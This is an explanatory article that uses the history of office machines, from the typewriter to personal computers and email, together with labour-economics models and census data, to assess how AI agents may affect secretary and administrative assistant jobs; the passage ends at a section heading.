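# What past office automation predicts about AI agents and assistant jobs

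## Assistant jobs, office machines and how automation affects a job

Secretaries and administrative assistants handle letters, calendars, records and telephone calls for the people they support. They held about 3.5 million jobs in the United States in 2024. Manufacturers have sold machines and software for this work since the 1870s, from the typewriter to the shared electronic calendar, and the newest products are programs that use artificial intelligence (AI). Economists study the older products partly because government counts going back to the nineteenth century show what happened to the number of typists, telephone operators and secretaries who worked with them. Most of that evidence is American, so it may apply less well elsewhere.

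"Assistant" here always means a person in one of these jobs. An AI agent is software that carries out a task of several steps by itself, using email, calendars, browsers and other programs. It is built on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to write more text. A chatbot answers the person typing to it and then waits for the next message. If asked to set up a meeting of four people, a chatbot drafts an invitation, while an AI agent compares the calendars, proposes a time, reads the replies and books the room.

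### Assistants and their neighbours in the office

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, lists the usual duties: answering telephones, scheduling appointments, arranging meetings, handling mail, preparing memos and invoices, editing documents, keeping files and databases, and basic bookkeeping. Some assistants also buy supplies and negotiate with vendors. Healthcare employs 30 percent of all assistants, more than twice the share of any other industry. A high school graduate who can use a word processor and a spreadsheet usually qualifies for a first job and learns the rest of the work in a few weeks. The Bureau divides the occupation into four categories.

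| Category | Jobs, 2024 | Median pay, May 2024 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,944,000 | $46,290 | Scheduling, correspondence and records in almost every industry |
| Medical | 850,000 | $44,640 | Transcribing dictation, taking simple patient histories, processing insurance payments |
| Executive | 502,800 | $74,260 | Research, reports and complex support for top managers |
| Legal | 156,300 | $54,140 | Summonses, motions and subpoenas, checking citations |

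Job titles are a poor guide to these categories. O*NET OnLine's *Executive Secretaries and Executive Administrative Assistants*, an entry in a Labor Department database of occupations, includes people who call themselves "administrative aide" or "office assistant". Experience and pay separate the groups better. Executive assistants typically need several years in other administrative jobs, and they earn about 60 percent more than general assistants. Legal and medical secretaries may train for several months, largely to learn the terminology and practices of their field.

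Much of the history of office automation concerns typists, bookkeeping clerks and telephone operators, whose occupations are separate from that of assistants. Typists turn drafts and recordings into clean text. Bookkeeping clerks record a firm's transactions and check the figures. Telephone operators once connected calls by hand, and those who remain mostly look up numbers and help with billing. Government statisticians group all of them with assistants, bank tellers, receptionists, data entry keyers and customer service representatives under office and administrative support. In 2025 the group included 1,532,400 bookkeeping clerks and only 40,400 word processors and typists, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

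The effect of past automation on typists and operators may not predict its effect on assistants. A typist or an operator did one thing for most of the day, so a machine that did the same thing could remove nearly the whole job. An assistant whose typing is automated still has to answer the telephone, keep the calendar, receive visitors and deal with the boss's temper.

### The machines

The dates below are rough periods in which each machine came into office use. Old equipment often stayed on the desk for decades afterwards.

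| Machine | Period | Task it touched |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | From 1874 | Writing and copying letters by hand |
| Punched-card tabulator | From 1890 | Counting and sorting records |
| Dictating machine | 1900s to 1920s | Taking shorthand in the manager's presence |
| Calculating and bookkeeping machines | 1900s to 1930s | Adding columns, posting entries to ledgers |
| Automatic telephone switching | 1910s to 1940s | Connecting calls by hand |
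| Mainframe computer | From the 1950s | Working out payrolls and bills |
| Photocopier | From the 1960s | Retyping and carbon copying |
| Word processor | 1970s | Retyping corrected drafts |
| Personal computer | From the 1980s | Typing, filing and finding documents |
| Email and shared calendars | From the 1990s | Mail, telephone messages, fixing meeting times |
| Chatbots | From late 2022 | Drafting and summarising text |
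| AI agents | From about 2025 | Whole errands, such as booking a trip and filing the receipts |

Several of these machines needed people to run them. Census clerks worked electric tabulators in 1890, and by 1905 many large American firms had young women operating calculating machines, according to Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*. American clerical employment doubled from 4.5 to 9 million between 1947 and 1956, and employers worried about unions and payroll bought mainframe computers, hoping to shrink the payroll. The computers processed information quickly, but clerks at keypunch machines still had to put every figure onto cards or tape first. Zocalo Public Square's *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder* quotes a manager in the late 1950s complaining of "just as many clerks and just as many key-punch operators as before". The number of clerical workers kept rising until the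 1980s.

### From the task to the job

Economists analyze such cases by looking first at tasks, then at jobs. A task is one unit of work, such as transcribing a letter or arranging a meeting. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats an industry's output as the result of many tasks, each of which a firm assigns to people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, demand for the people who did it falls, which is called the displacement effect. The output also becomes cheaper, so buyers may want more of it, which would raise demand for workers in the tasks that machines cannot do. This is called the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks that firms hire people to do.

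An office letter is a small example of all this. *The case of the disappearing secretary*, by the journalist Rowland Manthorpe, describes the routine before the computer, when a manager dictated a memo and a secretary took it down in shorthand, typed and copied it, then collated, distributed and filed the copies. In a simpler version with invented numbers, each letter takes an assistant 30 minutes, with 10 for dictation, 15 for typing and retyping, and 5 for copying and filing. A hundred letters a week take 50 hours.

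Now the office buys a word processor. The machine stores the text, so the assistant can correct a page without retyping it, and typing falls to 5 minutes a letter. The same hundred letters take about 33 hours, so the displacement effect is 17 hours a week. But each letter takes a third less of the assistant's time, so the managers may send more of them. At 150 letters the work is back to 50 hours, three quarters of it dictation, copying and filing. If someone must also maintain the stored templates and mailing lists, a new task, the total exceeds 50 hours.

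How a better machine affects the assistant's hours depends almost entirely on how many more letters the managers want. Economists measure this with the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the assistant's time is the only cost of a letter, improving the machine leaves the assistant's hours unchanged when the elasticity is one and reduces them when it is below one.

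Acemoglu and Restrepo give the general version. They order an industry's tasks from N − 1 to N by how much better people are at them than machines. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where each task keeps a fixed share of the industry's income, workers receive the fraction N − I of that income as wages. With N at 1 and I at 0.4, workers get 60 percent. If automation moves I to 0.5, they get 50 percent, and the industry's income has to grow by a fifth to restore total wages. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, workers get 60 percent again, and total wages recover without any growth in income.

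A machine only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces is worse for workers than a much cheaper one. Both displace the same people, but the slightly cheaper machine barely lowers the cost of the output, so demand grows little and employers have little reason to hire. Acemoglu and Restrepo see this risk as greatest where the replaced workers' wages were already low. Assistants' median pay in May 2024 was $47,460, a little below the $49,500 for all US workers, so the point applies to them at least in part.

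The framework divides work between people and machines, which is too coarse for an office. A manager who types her own memo takes a task from an assistant, although no machine does the typing. "Task reallocation" covers shifts of work both to machines and to other kinds of worker, and the second has been very important for assistants. Even a simple software feature can affect jobs in different ways. Dillender and Forsythe (2019), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, give the example of mail merge, which prints one letter to a long list of people. An office worker who masters it saves hours, and her employer can then give her other duties or cut a post.

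Office workers have gained new tasks too. Acemoglu and Restrepo list administrative assistants among the existing occupations that took on more specialised functions because of software. They also find that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose titles or tasks changed. That is a generous measure, since an occupation counts even if only its title changed.

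### The long curve, and who counted it

Office and administrative support grew from less than 12 percent of US employment in 1950 to about 17 percent by 1980, then returned to its 1950s level by 2019, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of Dillender and Forsythe's work.

Patent records give a reasonable explanation for the rise in the clerical share. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) draws on research that linked patents to new job titles. Between 1940 and 1980, inventions related to factory jobs tended to replace workers, while those related to clerical jobs tended to add to what workers could do. The clerical share began to fall as personal computers spread. In 1984, 46 percent of secretaries used a computer at work, and by 1989 the figure was 77 percent.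 The timing suggests a link, though women's employment and schooling were changing over the same decades. The clerical share was also high in Britain and France in the mid-1980s, at 17 to 18 percent and 16 percent respectively, according to Manthorpe.

An occupation's share of US employment can fall for years while its headcount hardly moves, because total employment has grown a great deal since 1980. Deming and colleagues prefer shares because the size of the labour force changes. For someone wondering whether there will be a job to apply for, the headcount is often the better guide.

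For figures covering long periods, researchers use the census, held every ten years, and, from 2001, the American Community Survey, a large yearly questionnaire. The Current Population Survey, usually called the household survey, is a monthly survey of people about their own work. The employer survey, officially Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, collects information from firms about their staff and leaves out the self-employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics relies heavily on the employer survey for its job totals.

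Estimates of the number of secretaries and administrative assistants depend heavily on the source. In the household survey, the number fell from about 3.5 million in 2004 to 2.1 million twenty years later, as KLKN-TV's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* reported in July 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of jobs for 2024 was 3.45 million, so comparing it with the 2004 household figure would wrongly suggest almost no change. The sources probably differ mainly because workers and employers describe the same job differently. For example, a woman who tells an interviewer that she is an office manager may be reported as a secretary by her employer. A count of jobs also includes people with two jobs twice, but that cannot account for a gap of 1.3 million. The gap is proportionally smaller for office and administrative support as a whole. The household survey recently counted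 just under 16 million people in this group, according to the Bureau, whereas the figures in its *Employment Projections* (2026) imply some 18.8 million jobs in 2025, about 11 percent of all US jobs.

Statisticians have also redrawn the categories. Before 1910 the census put all office workers under "clerks and copyists". Then came "stenographers and typists", and "secretary" entered the list only in 1940, as the economist David Deming recounts in Forked Lightning's *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*. To compare across years, Deming and colleagues fit every census to one set of broad groups. Broader groups make comparisons over time safer, so a century-long series for secretaries alone deserves some suspicion. The size of the fall also depends on the group chosen. Deming's narrower selection of office occupations also peaks in 1980, at 12.7 percent of workers, but then falls by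 nearly half, to 6.8 percent in 2022.

Manthorpe argues that some routine clerical work turned into human resources, business operations and compliance, though he doesn't measure how much. Deming and colleagues make a related point about managers, whose numbers may have grown partly because employers give out the title more freely. If these accounts are right, the fall in administrative employment overstates how much administrative work has disappeared.

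### From the record to a prediction

Extending past trends and assuming that AI agents will have the same effect as the old machine they most resemble are both weak ways to forecast. Mainframes and personal computers were both computers, and their sellers promised employers much the same savings. Yet clerical employment grew through the mainframe's first decades, and its share of all jobs shrank once personal computers spread. The difference came from the tasks involved. Mainframes required people to enter data, while text on a personal computer was typed once, often by the manager, and anyone could then correct, copy or find it without a clerk.

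A prediction from history needs a mechanism, such as "the machine needs an operator" or "cheaper letters mean many more letters", and some reason to think the mechanism still works with the new machine. Even careful people get the second part wrong. A 1986 National Academies report, which Manthorpe quotes, concluded that computers would displace few secretaries because their tasks, like those of nurses, were so varied and so bound up with social relations at work. This was a sensible reading of the evidence up to then, but it missed that managers would start doing much of the work themselves.

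Liu et al. (2025) give a similar warning based on a much longer record. They find that over two centuries, new technology consistently raised demand for occupations with more education, higher pay and a larger share of women. They expect AI to reverse this pattern and shift demand towards jobs with less education, lower pay and more men, because it mainly substitutes for cognitive tasks. Assistants, nearly 97 percent of whom were women in 2004, might therefore not benefit from AI as the earlier pattern alone would suggest. The predicted reversal comes from a model and still needs to be tested against actual outcomes.

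The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it assumes in its projections that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. It adds that its methods would probably stop giving reasonable results if progress became much faster.

Measures of AI exposure do not supply the missing mechanism either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) sorts occupations from low to very high exposure. It combines theoretical exposure (the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or help with) with observed exposure (based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot). The theoretical scores assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, before AI agents were in general use. The Bureau warns that the categories do not forecast job losses, and that the underlying studies treat an occupation as a set of independent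 tasks, without accounting for one task holding up another. In the office with the word processor, such a score would mark the typing as exposed but would not predict whether the managers will want 100 letters a week or 150.

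## The typewriter, a machine that created office jobs

Managers wanted many more letters once they had typewriters. An experienced typist could produce about 75 words a minute, compared with 25 by pen, according to *Investing in Information* (Yates, 1991). If the number of letters had stayed the same, two in three writers would have had nothing to do. Instead, the number of secretaries, typists and stenographers (people who take dictation in shorthand) in the United States grew from fewer than 2,000 in 1880 to 1.2 million in 1940, according to census counts in *Keys to Upward Mobility* (Rashid, 2025).

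### Slow sales, then a rush

E. Remington & Sons, a maker of guns, sewing machines and farm equipment, put the first commercially successful typewriter on sale on 1 July 1874. It wrote only in capitals, the typist could not see the line she was typing, and a foot treadle returned the carriage. The makers expected novelists and poets to buy it and called it the "literary piano". Remington brought out a much better model, with lower-case letters, in 1878, but sales did not surge until several years later. *The Woman and the Typewriter* (Hoke, 1979) gives Remington's sales as 1,200 machines in 1881, 1,400 in 1882 and 14,000 in 1887. By 1900 the company had sold more than half a million.

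The main change by the late 1880s was in the typewriter's customers. Before the middle of the century, owners ran small firms by talking to people and wrote down little except accounts and letters to outsiders. Yates traces the first large flows of internal reports to the railroads, whose managers had to control staff spread over long distances. Manufacturers followed between 1880 and 1920. Many of their managers adopted "systematic management", a doctrine under which staff documented every operation, sent reports up the hierarchy and received written orders back. Size alone did not produce the paperwork. The Illinois Central, at one point the longest railroad in the country, faced little competition and kept only minimal internal records until a new president took over in 1887.

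The typewriter also made copying easier. Carbon paper had existed since early in the century, but the pens of the time tore it. A strong typist using thin paper could make up to ten copies at once. Before that, a clerk copied an outgoing letter by pressing it against the damp tissue pages of a bound book, and folded incoming letters into pigeonholes. Anyone tracing an exchange had to search in several places. Vertical filing, which reached American businesses in 1893, put all the papers on one subject into one upright folder. Yates finds some evidence that managers wrote more once they knew they could find a document again, which would have meant more typing, copying and filing.

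Before the typewriter, managers and even owners sometimes wrote out their own letters. Touch typing took training, so the work moved to lower-paid specialists, usually clerks. This task reallocation favoured assistants until managers with personal computers began typing for themselves.

### Women take the new jobs

Rashid's counts cover stenographers, typists and secretaries together.

| Year | Men | Women | Women's share |
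|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 1,634 | 232 | 12% |
| 1900 | 27,066 | 79,791 | 75% |
| 1920 | 83,975 | 584,439 | 87% |
| 1940 | 87,282 | 1,119,598 | 93% |

The number of men rose as well, so women did not push men out of this occupation. Hoke gives quite different figures for 1880, about 2,000 women among 5,000 workers, but the occupation was tiny on either count. The later growth slightly overstates the typewriter's effect, because some of it is old work under a new job title. Researchers have sorted the old census answers into the occupations of 1950, and a man who copied letters by hand in 1880 is probably counted as a general clerk. Women's share of all clerical workers rose from 2.5 percent in 1870 to 52.5 percent in 1930, according to Marketplace's *How the typewriter propelled women into the office* (2021).

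Women had good reason to want these jobs. In northeastern cities at the end of the nineteenth century, a typist or stenographer earned $6 to $15 a week, compared with $1.50 to $8 in a factory and $2 to $5 in domestic service. Employers had reason to hire women because men cost far more. The Young Women's Christian Association (YWCA) in New York opened a six-month typing course for eight women in 1881. Preachers attacked the course from the pulpit, but by 1890 the United States had some 1,300 private schools of stenography and typing.

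Women had been cheaper to hire than men before 1880 too, so low pay doesn't explain the timing. Rotella (1981), in *The Transformation of the American Office*, finds that offices hired women at about the time they adopted the new machines, and argues that the machines reduced the firm-specific skill in clerical work, meaning knowledge useful to only one employer, such as how a firm keeps its ledgers and treats its customers. A clerk in 1870 took time to learn these things, and an employer who had paid for that training wanted him to stay. Most offices expected a woman to leave when she married, and many dismissed her if she didn't. But typing was much the same in every office, so a woman could learn it at school before she was hired, and her employer lost little when she left.

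Goldin (1980), in *The Historical Evolution of Female Earnings Functions and Occupations*, looks at the same change from the worker's side. In a 1940 survey of 724 women in Philadelphia offices, pay rose by about 3.4 percent for each year of experience and fell by only 1.8 percent for each year spent at home. Goldin describes clerical work as the first "career" with wide appeal to women, meaning a job they could plan around, leave and return to. Women's clerical employment grew by 6.8 percent a year between 1890 and 1930, compared with 1.4 percent in manufacturing. The survey was taken after this growth, so Goldin has to assume that the pay pattern was similar earlier.

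*The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing*, a history of British clerical work, presents good evidence against some historians' stronger claim that machines made office work less skilled altogether. Real salaries at the Great Western Railway more than doubled between 1870 and 1933, and many Victorian clerks had been copyists, doing piecework that required little beyond literacy and neat handwriting. Compared with that work, typing was "a significant upgrading". This evidence doesn't undermine Rotella's argument, which requires only that workers can take their skill from one employer to the next, as they can with some difficult skills.

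### What happened to women's work overall

Rashid asks how much the typewriter raised the share of women in paid work. Counties with many typists may also have had more liberal attitudes to working women, so simply comparing counties could mislead. Instead, Rashid predicts how many typists each county should have gained based on its mix of industries in 1880, before most firms had bought a typewriter. For each industry, Rashid multiplies its share of the county's workers in 1880 by its national gain in typists from 1880 to 1920, as a fraction of its 1880 workforce, then adds up the results. Economists call this a shift-share design.

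A county might have 10 percent of its workers in printing and the rest in farming. If printers nationwide added 20 typists for every 100 workers they had in 1880, and farms added none, the county's predicted gain is 2 typists per 100 workers. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to two neighbouring counties in New York State. Kings County had more printing and publishing than Nassau, which had more construction, and Kings gained more typists.

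Rashid finds that women were 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more likely to be in the labour force in 1920 for each extra point of predicted gain, compared with an average of 26 percent that year. The prediction has no such relation to women's work in 1870 or 1880, and the effect appears only from 1900. The result holds when Rashid uses Canadian industry trends instead of American ones. A separate test uses 49 counties that already had a women's Christian association, the kind of body that later taught typing. Participation there rose 2.7 points more than elsewhere after the typewriter arrived.

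Rashid calculates from these estimates that without the typewriter women's labour force participation in 1920 would have been 4 to 7 percentage points lower, or about 1.7 million fewer women. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to accept. Only 584,000 women were typists, stenographers or secretaries in 1920, so about two-thirds of the effect must come from women in other jobs. The typewriter may well have led to some of those jobs. But the industries that hired typists were also buying telephones and filing cabinets and taking on other clerks, and the study's design cannot separate the effects of these changes. The calculation also applies differences between counties to the whole country, although a county can gain women workers partly at its neighbours' expense. The figure probably reflects the arrival of the paper-based office as a whole, of which the typewriter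 was one important part.

The effect on participation was almost the same for White women (1.55 points) and Black women (1.45 points), but White women went into clerical work in many industries, while Black women moved from farm work into domestic service. Rashid attributes this move to Black women taking over housework that White women had left for the office. In 1910, 95 percent of employed Black women worked in agriculture or in domestic and personal service, according to Goldin's *Women's Employment and Technological Change*. So the typewriter also created household jobs, which often kept Black women apart from their husbands.

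Among White women, typists also married better-paid men. Their husbands earned 6.6 percent more in 1940 than the husbands of their sisters who had not been typists.

### The machine, the schools and the large firm

Some offices employed women before typewriters were sold. The US Treasury hired women during the Civil War to trim banknotes and then gave them other clerical work, at $900 a year when male clerks earned $1,200 to $1,800. Hoke calls the typewriter a catalyst. He argues that it would have gone largely unnoticed without growing firms, educated women and low female wages, and that these would probably have brought women into offices eventually without it.

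Firms' demand for clerks is clear in manufacturing, where clerks rose from about 1 percent of workers in 1880 to over 6 percent in 1910. Michaels (2006), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination, and the Demand for Information Processing*, tests whether firms with many different kinds of production worker needed more paperwork to coordinate them. Makers of transport equipment, for instance, employ many trades, while textile mills employ few. The industries with the most varied workforces in 1880 added the most clerks over the next thirty years. In an industry one standard deviation above the average in variety, clerks' share of the workforce grew by 1 to 2 percentage points more than in an average industry. Average plant size had no such relation to clerical jobs, although Michaels cannot rule out that the growth of whole firms played a part. Men took most of the new clerical jobs in manufacturing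 up to 1910, so the demand for clerks was not simply a demand for women.

Schools supplied the workers. Rashid finds more women typists in states that had made schooling compulsory by 1900, and no similar pattern for men. The number of girls finishing high school then grew by about 6 percent a year up to 1930. In Michaels's data, clerks' pay held steady relative to that of other manufacturing workers until 1910 while their numbers multiplied, which suggests that employers' demand drove much of the growth. Goldin puts women's clerical pay at 1.75 times their factory pay in 1890 and only 1.27 times in 1930, which fits a later period in which schools turned out typists faster than offices needed them. The two series cover different workers, so it is only a reasonable guess that demand led at first and supply later.

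On this evidence the typewriter explains who got the jobs better than it explains how many there were.

### When cheaper work means more workers

Cheaper documents add to assistants' hours only if buyers want enough more of them, and "enough" has an exact value in a simple case.

Suppose a document takes *a* hours of an assistant's time and costs the buyer *p*. Buyers want q = A × p^(−e) documents, where *e* is the demand elasticity and *A* stands for everything except price that affects demand. Assistants work a × q hours in total.

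A machine now cuts the hours per document to a fraction *f* of what they were, and the price falls in the same proportion. Buyers then want A × (f × p)^(−e) documents, which is the old quantity times f^(−e). Each document takes f × a hours, so total hours change by a factor of f × f^(−e), or f^(1−e).

If the machine halves the hours per document, f is 0.5.

| Elasticity | Documents | Hours per document | Total hours |
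|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 0.5 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |

The same machine raises employment by 41 percent in the first case and cuts it by 29 percent in the last.

The result assumes that wages stay the same, that the elasticity is the same at every price, that nothing else changes demand, and that the same kind of worker does the remaining hours. The strictest assumption is that the price falls as fast as the hours do, which holds only if the assistant's time is the whole cost of the document. If it is half the cost, and the rest is the manager's time deciding what to write, halving the assistant's hours cuts the full cost by only a quarter. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, buyers then want just 54 percent more documents, and the assistant's hours fall by 23 percent. To keep the hours where they were, the elasticity would have to be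 about 2.4.

The typewriter tripled writing speed, so *f* is about one third. If that alone had raised the clerks' share of manufacturing jobs sixfold, the elasticity would have to be about 2.6. Clerks also did much besides typing, so the saving on the whole job was smaller and the required elasticity even higher. Demand is unlikely to have responded that strongly to price. *A* probably rose too, as firms came to want written reports for reasons that had little to do with the cost of a page.

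Michaels's model offers another reason why the response was so strong. Most early manufacturers had no clerks, and foremen coordinated the work by word of mouth. Cheaper equipment made written records worth keeping, and a firm that adopted them went from no clerks to several in one step. Once nearly every firm kept records, even cheaper equipment mainly replaced existing clerks. So the elasticity of demand for office work can be high when a service is new and then fall as more firms adopt it. Between 1960 and 2000, clerks fell from 14.4 to 11.4 percent of manufacturing workers. The share fell faster in industries with the most varied workforces, the same kind that had once hired clerks fastest.

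### Machines that run without an operator

The formula leaves out another difference between computers and typewriters, because it assumes that every document still takes some of an assistant's time. That was true of typewriters, since each extra page took a typist more time.

Without an operator, *f* goes to zero. If the elasticity is above one, the formula then predicts unlimited hiring, which is absurd because people want only a limited number of letters, even free ones. When a letter takes no assistant's time, total hours are zero however many letters people want, so the elasticity no longer matters.

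In the invented office, each letter takes the assistant half an hour. If software does all of the typing, each letter takes 15 minutes, and the managers would have to send 200 letters a week instead of 100 to keep the assistant's 50 hours. That is conceivable. If software also takes the dictation and files the copies, the letters need none of the assistant's time, however many the managers send. Telephone operators faced this problem when automatic switches let callers connect themselves.

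New machines create some jobs for operators, but often few. Michaels finds that in the industries where computers displaced the most clerks, the extra computer staff equaled only about a twentieth of the extra clerks lost.

A machine can also need an operator but not a specialist. Someone still has to type on a personal computer, but that person doesn't have to be a typist. Growing demand creates jobs for assistants only if each extra unit of output takes human time and assistants do that work.

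### Assistant services that AI agents could make cheap

An AI agent that books a trip still leaves some work for a person, such as explaining what is wanted, approving the price and dealing with a cancelled flight. Suppose an errand that took an assistant 30 minutes now takes 3, so *f* is 0.1. If the assistant does the remaining work, the formula gives more than three times the old hours at an elasticity of 1.5 and less than a third of them at 0.5. An agent that saved more time would make both the increase and the decrease larger.

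For many services the elasticity is probably low, because something other than price limits the quantity. A medical secretary processes insurance payments for the patients who come, and cheaper processing does not increase the number of patients. Legal secretaries prepare summonses only for the cases their firm has. Meetings are a less obvious example. Booking one may soon cost almost nothing, but most of the cost has always been the time of the people who attend.

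Growth is more likely in services that most office workers now do without, such as background research before meetings, notes and reminders afterward, supplier comparisons, and follow-ups with people who haven't replied. Executive assistants do this work for top managers, but almost everyone else is in roughly the position of a manufacturer in 1880 that had no clerks.

The amount people can read may also limit the growth in documents. Yates describes how, by about 1920, cheap document production had left the Executive Committee at the chemical company Du Pont with more reports than it could read, so it had a room equipped to display the figures as charts. AI agents can read and summarise documents as well as write them, so this limit may matter less now than it did then.

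It is harder to predict who would do the three minutes of work. Operating a typewriter well took months of training, which is largely why typists did the work. Instructing an AI agent in ordinary English takes much less training, so the person who wants the trip can usually do it. An assistant is likely to keep the work where the boss's time is very expensive, or where the work depends on knowing people, such as persuading another executive's office to move a meeting.

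This weakens the hopeful comparison with the typewriter, because the unmet demand is mostly among people who have never had an assistant. A firm that bought its first typewriter in 1887 had to find someone to operate it, but a worker who gets a first AI agent has nobody to hand the three minutes of work to and is unlikely to hire anyone to do it.

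## How the secretary's tasks moved to software, managers and other staff

In 1975 a manager who wanted a letter typed gave it to an assistant. By 2015 most managers typed their own letters, and that typing was counted as management work in job statistics.

When an office gets new equipment, each of an assistant's tasks usually moves to a machine, moves to the manager, or stays with the assistant, who does more of it. Search software now finds old documents, managers answer their own mail, and many assistants coordinate whole teams instead of looking after one boss. A count of jobs combines these effects, so two offices could lose the same number of assistants even if software took over the work in one and managers took it over in the other.

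### Typing pools

Around 1970, "word processing" meant a way of organising typists. IBM promoted the phrase to sell dictating machines and automatic typewriters, especially the Magnetic Tape Selectric Typewriter, which went on sale in 1964. It recorded every keystroke on tape. A typist corrected mistakes by backspacing and typing over them, then put in a clean sheet, and the machine retyped the page at about 175 words a minute. The machine cost $7,875 in 1972, and an operator needed several months to master it.

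An office could justify such an expensive machine only by keeping it busy. Its promoters therefore wanted companies to move typing from individual assistants to a central pool of full-time typists working from recorded dictation. They also disliked how little control managers had over an assistant's day. *Machinery for managers* (Schirvar, 2023) quotes the American Management Association's 1974 complaint that "it's very hard to establish procedures and controls over what she does".

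Walter Kleinschrod, a trade-magazine editor who championed typing pools, cited findings that a secretary might spend only 19 percent of her time typing and proofreading, and 2 percent taking dictation. He thought she probably typed badly as a result. But by his figures, a pool would take over about a fifth of her job, and she would still answer the telephone, keep the files and receive visitors.

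Word processing pools disappointed many companies that tried them, especially where the documents were complicated. One organisation removed every typewriter from its floors over a weekend so that staff had to use the new pool. An operator in Evanston, Illinois, wrote to a trade magazine in 1972 that two-thirds of the word processing staff in her office had left within a year. She also predicted that easy correction would lead to endless rewriting. By 1975 an IBM vice-president had admitted that the company pushed pools onto customers they did not suit.

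Law firms adopted word processors more readily, because they produce long documents from standard paragraphs and need every word to be right. More than two-thirds had word processing systems by 1982. Elsewhere, the price kept the machines in typing pools. One of the early models with a full-page screen cost $18,000 in 1977, and few companies would spend that much on a machine for one assistant. By 1980 a simpler machine cost about $7,000, and the personal computers that followed were even cheaper.

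### The keyboard moves to the manager's desk

In the 1970s, psychologists at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, studied how offices corrected typed documents. As Schirvar recounts, the executive marked up the page and the secretary retyped it, over and over until the document was finished. A word processor shortened the retyping, but the two still had to pass drafts back and forth. If the executive did the typing, most of that exchange disappeared too.

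Moving secretaries' tasks to other staff appealed to employers trying to cut payroll. According to Schirvar, senior executives in the 1980s used personal computers to transfer clerical tasks from secretaries and typists to middle managers. Most of these managers saw the keyboard as women's clerical equipment and had to be persuaded to use it, so computer makers advertised the machine as an aid to thought that would free a man from depending on his secretary.

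The software also had to become easier to use, because a company could order a secretary to learn a complicated machine, but a manager might refuse. Designers at Xerox and elsewhere therefore worked on programs that people without a secretary's skills could use. In the early 1970s the Xerox researchers had treated secretaries as the typical computer users, but by the mid-1980s they had managers in mind. The months of training that had once limited typing to typists mattered less each year.

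Manthorpe's mother, a British secretary, went on maternity leave in 1982 and came back to find that the bosses had started typing, "seemingly overnight". Other offices took longer to change, and in the United States sales of electronic typewriters kept growing until at least 1988.

Senior people were much better than junior people at resisting changes to how they worked. Companies found it easier to put secretaries into a pool than to make top managers use a shared calendar or a project-tracking program. Executive assistant jobs survived in larger numbers than typist jobs, probably in part because the people the assistants worked for had the authority to keep them.

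### Messages, diaries and travel

Taking a telephone message used to require a person at the telephone. By the late 1980s, new office telephones could record messages and forward calls. The manager still had to listen to each message, decide whether it mattered and call back, and an assistant had previously done much of that sorting. Businesses were also adopting fax machines. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a million American businesses had them by the late 1980s, compared with 50,000 in 1983.

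Email divided the work in a similar way. Software delivered messages and kept copies, which had once required a typist, a mailroom and a filing cabinet. The account holder had to read, sort and answer the messages.

The diary used to be a book on the assistant's desk, and Manthorpe notes that keeping it could bring real influence. Shared calendars let everyone see when others were free, and most people now arrange their own meetings. Since airlines and hotels began selling directly to the public online, ordinary office workers also book their own travel and file the receipts afterward. Manthorpe calls all this "shadow work" and suggests that a middle manager of the 1970s would find it hard to believe that things had improved.

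Machines eliminated some of the secretary's tasks. When NASA changed a page of a manual in the 1960s, somebody had to find every copy in the building and replace the old sheet. A single online copy only has to be changed once. Machines also eliminated carbon copying, collating and most filing.

Other tasks stopped without being automated. A manager whose secretary knew shorthand could have a full record of every meeting, but such minutes were worth the secretary's time only while the secretary was there anyway. A 1996 report by the British Institute for Employment Studies, quoted by Manthorpe, found that a few bullet points were now often enough, and that managers often wrote them down themselves.

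The same institute found that secretaries typed less than before, but their bosses expected the work to look better and contain fewer errors. Many secretaries now worked for a group instead of one person. Younger secretaries tended to welcome this because they disliked the subservience of working for one boss and had less patience with difficult executives. Others struggled with several people competing for their time. This evidence is from Britain in the middle of the change, and it describes the assistants who still had jobs.

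### What employers asked for

Job advertisements can be used to measure how much the work changed under the same job title. In *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017) used the text of about 4.2 million advertisements printed in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* between 1960 and 2000. They wrote software to separate the advertisements and match each job title to an official occupation, then counted words that earlier research had linked to particular kinds of task.

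Words for routine mental work, such as bookkeeping, fell from 1.01 to 0.57 per thousand words of job ads between the early 1960s and the late 1990s. Words for dealing with people, such as negotiating and advising, rose from 3.36 to 5.83 per thousand. The economists found that changes within occupations mattered at least as much to the decline in routine tasks as the shrinking of routine occupations.

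These figures cover all occupations, so they don't show how much the assistant's job changed. Advertisements also include only what employers think worth printing. An employer may stop mentioning typing because every applicant can type, even if the person hired will type all day. That could exaggerate the fall in routine work. The bias from using three big-city newspapers looks smaller, since the mix of occupations in the advertisements resembles the census, and Atalay and colleagues get similar results when they allow for location. Dillender and Forsythe, using online advertisements from a later period, also find that employers broadened office jobs as they adopted new software.

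So office machines could change assistants' work even if the number of assistants held steady, and a fall in that number understates how much the work has changed for those who remain.

### One machine, two results

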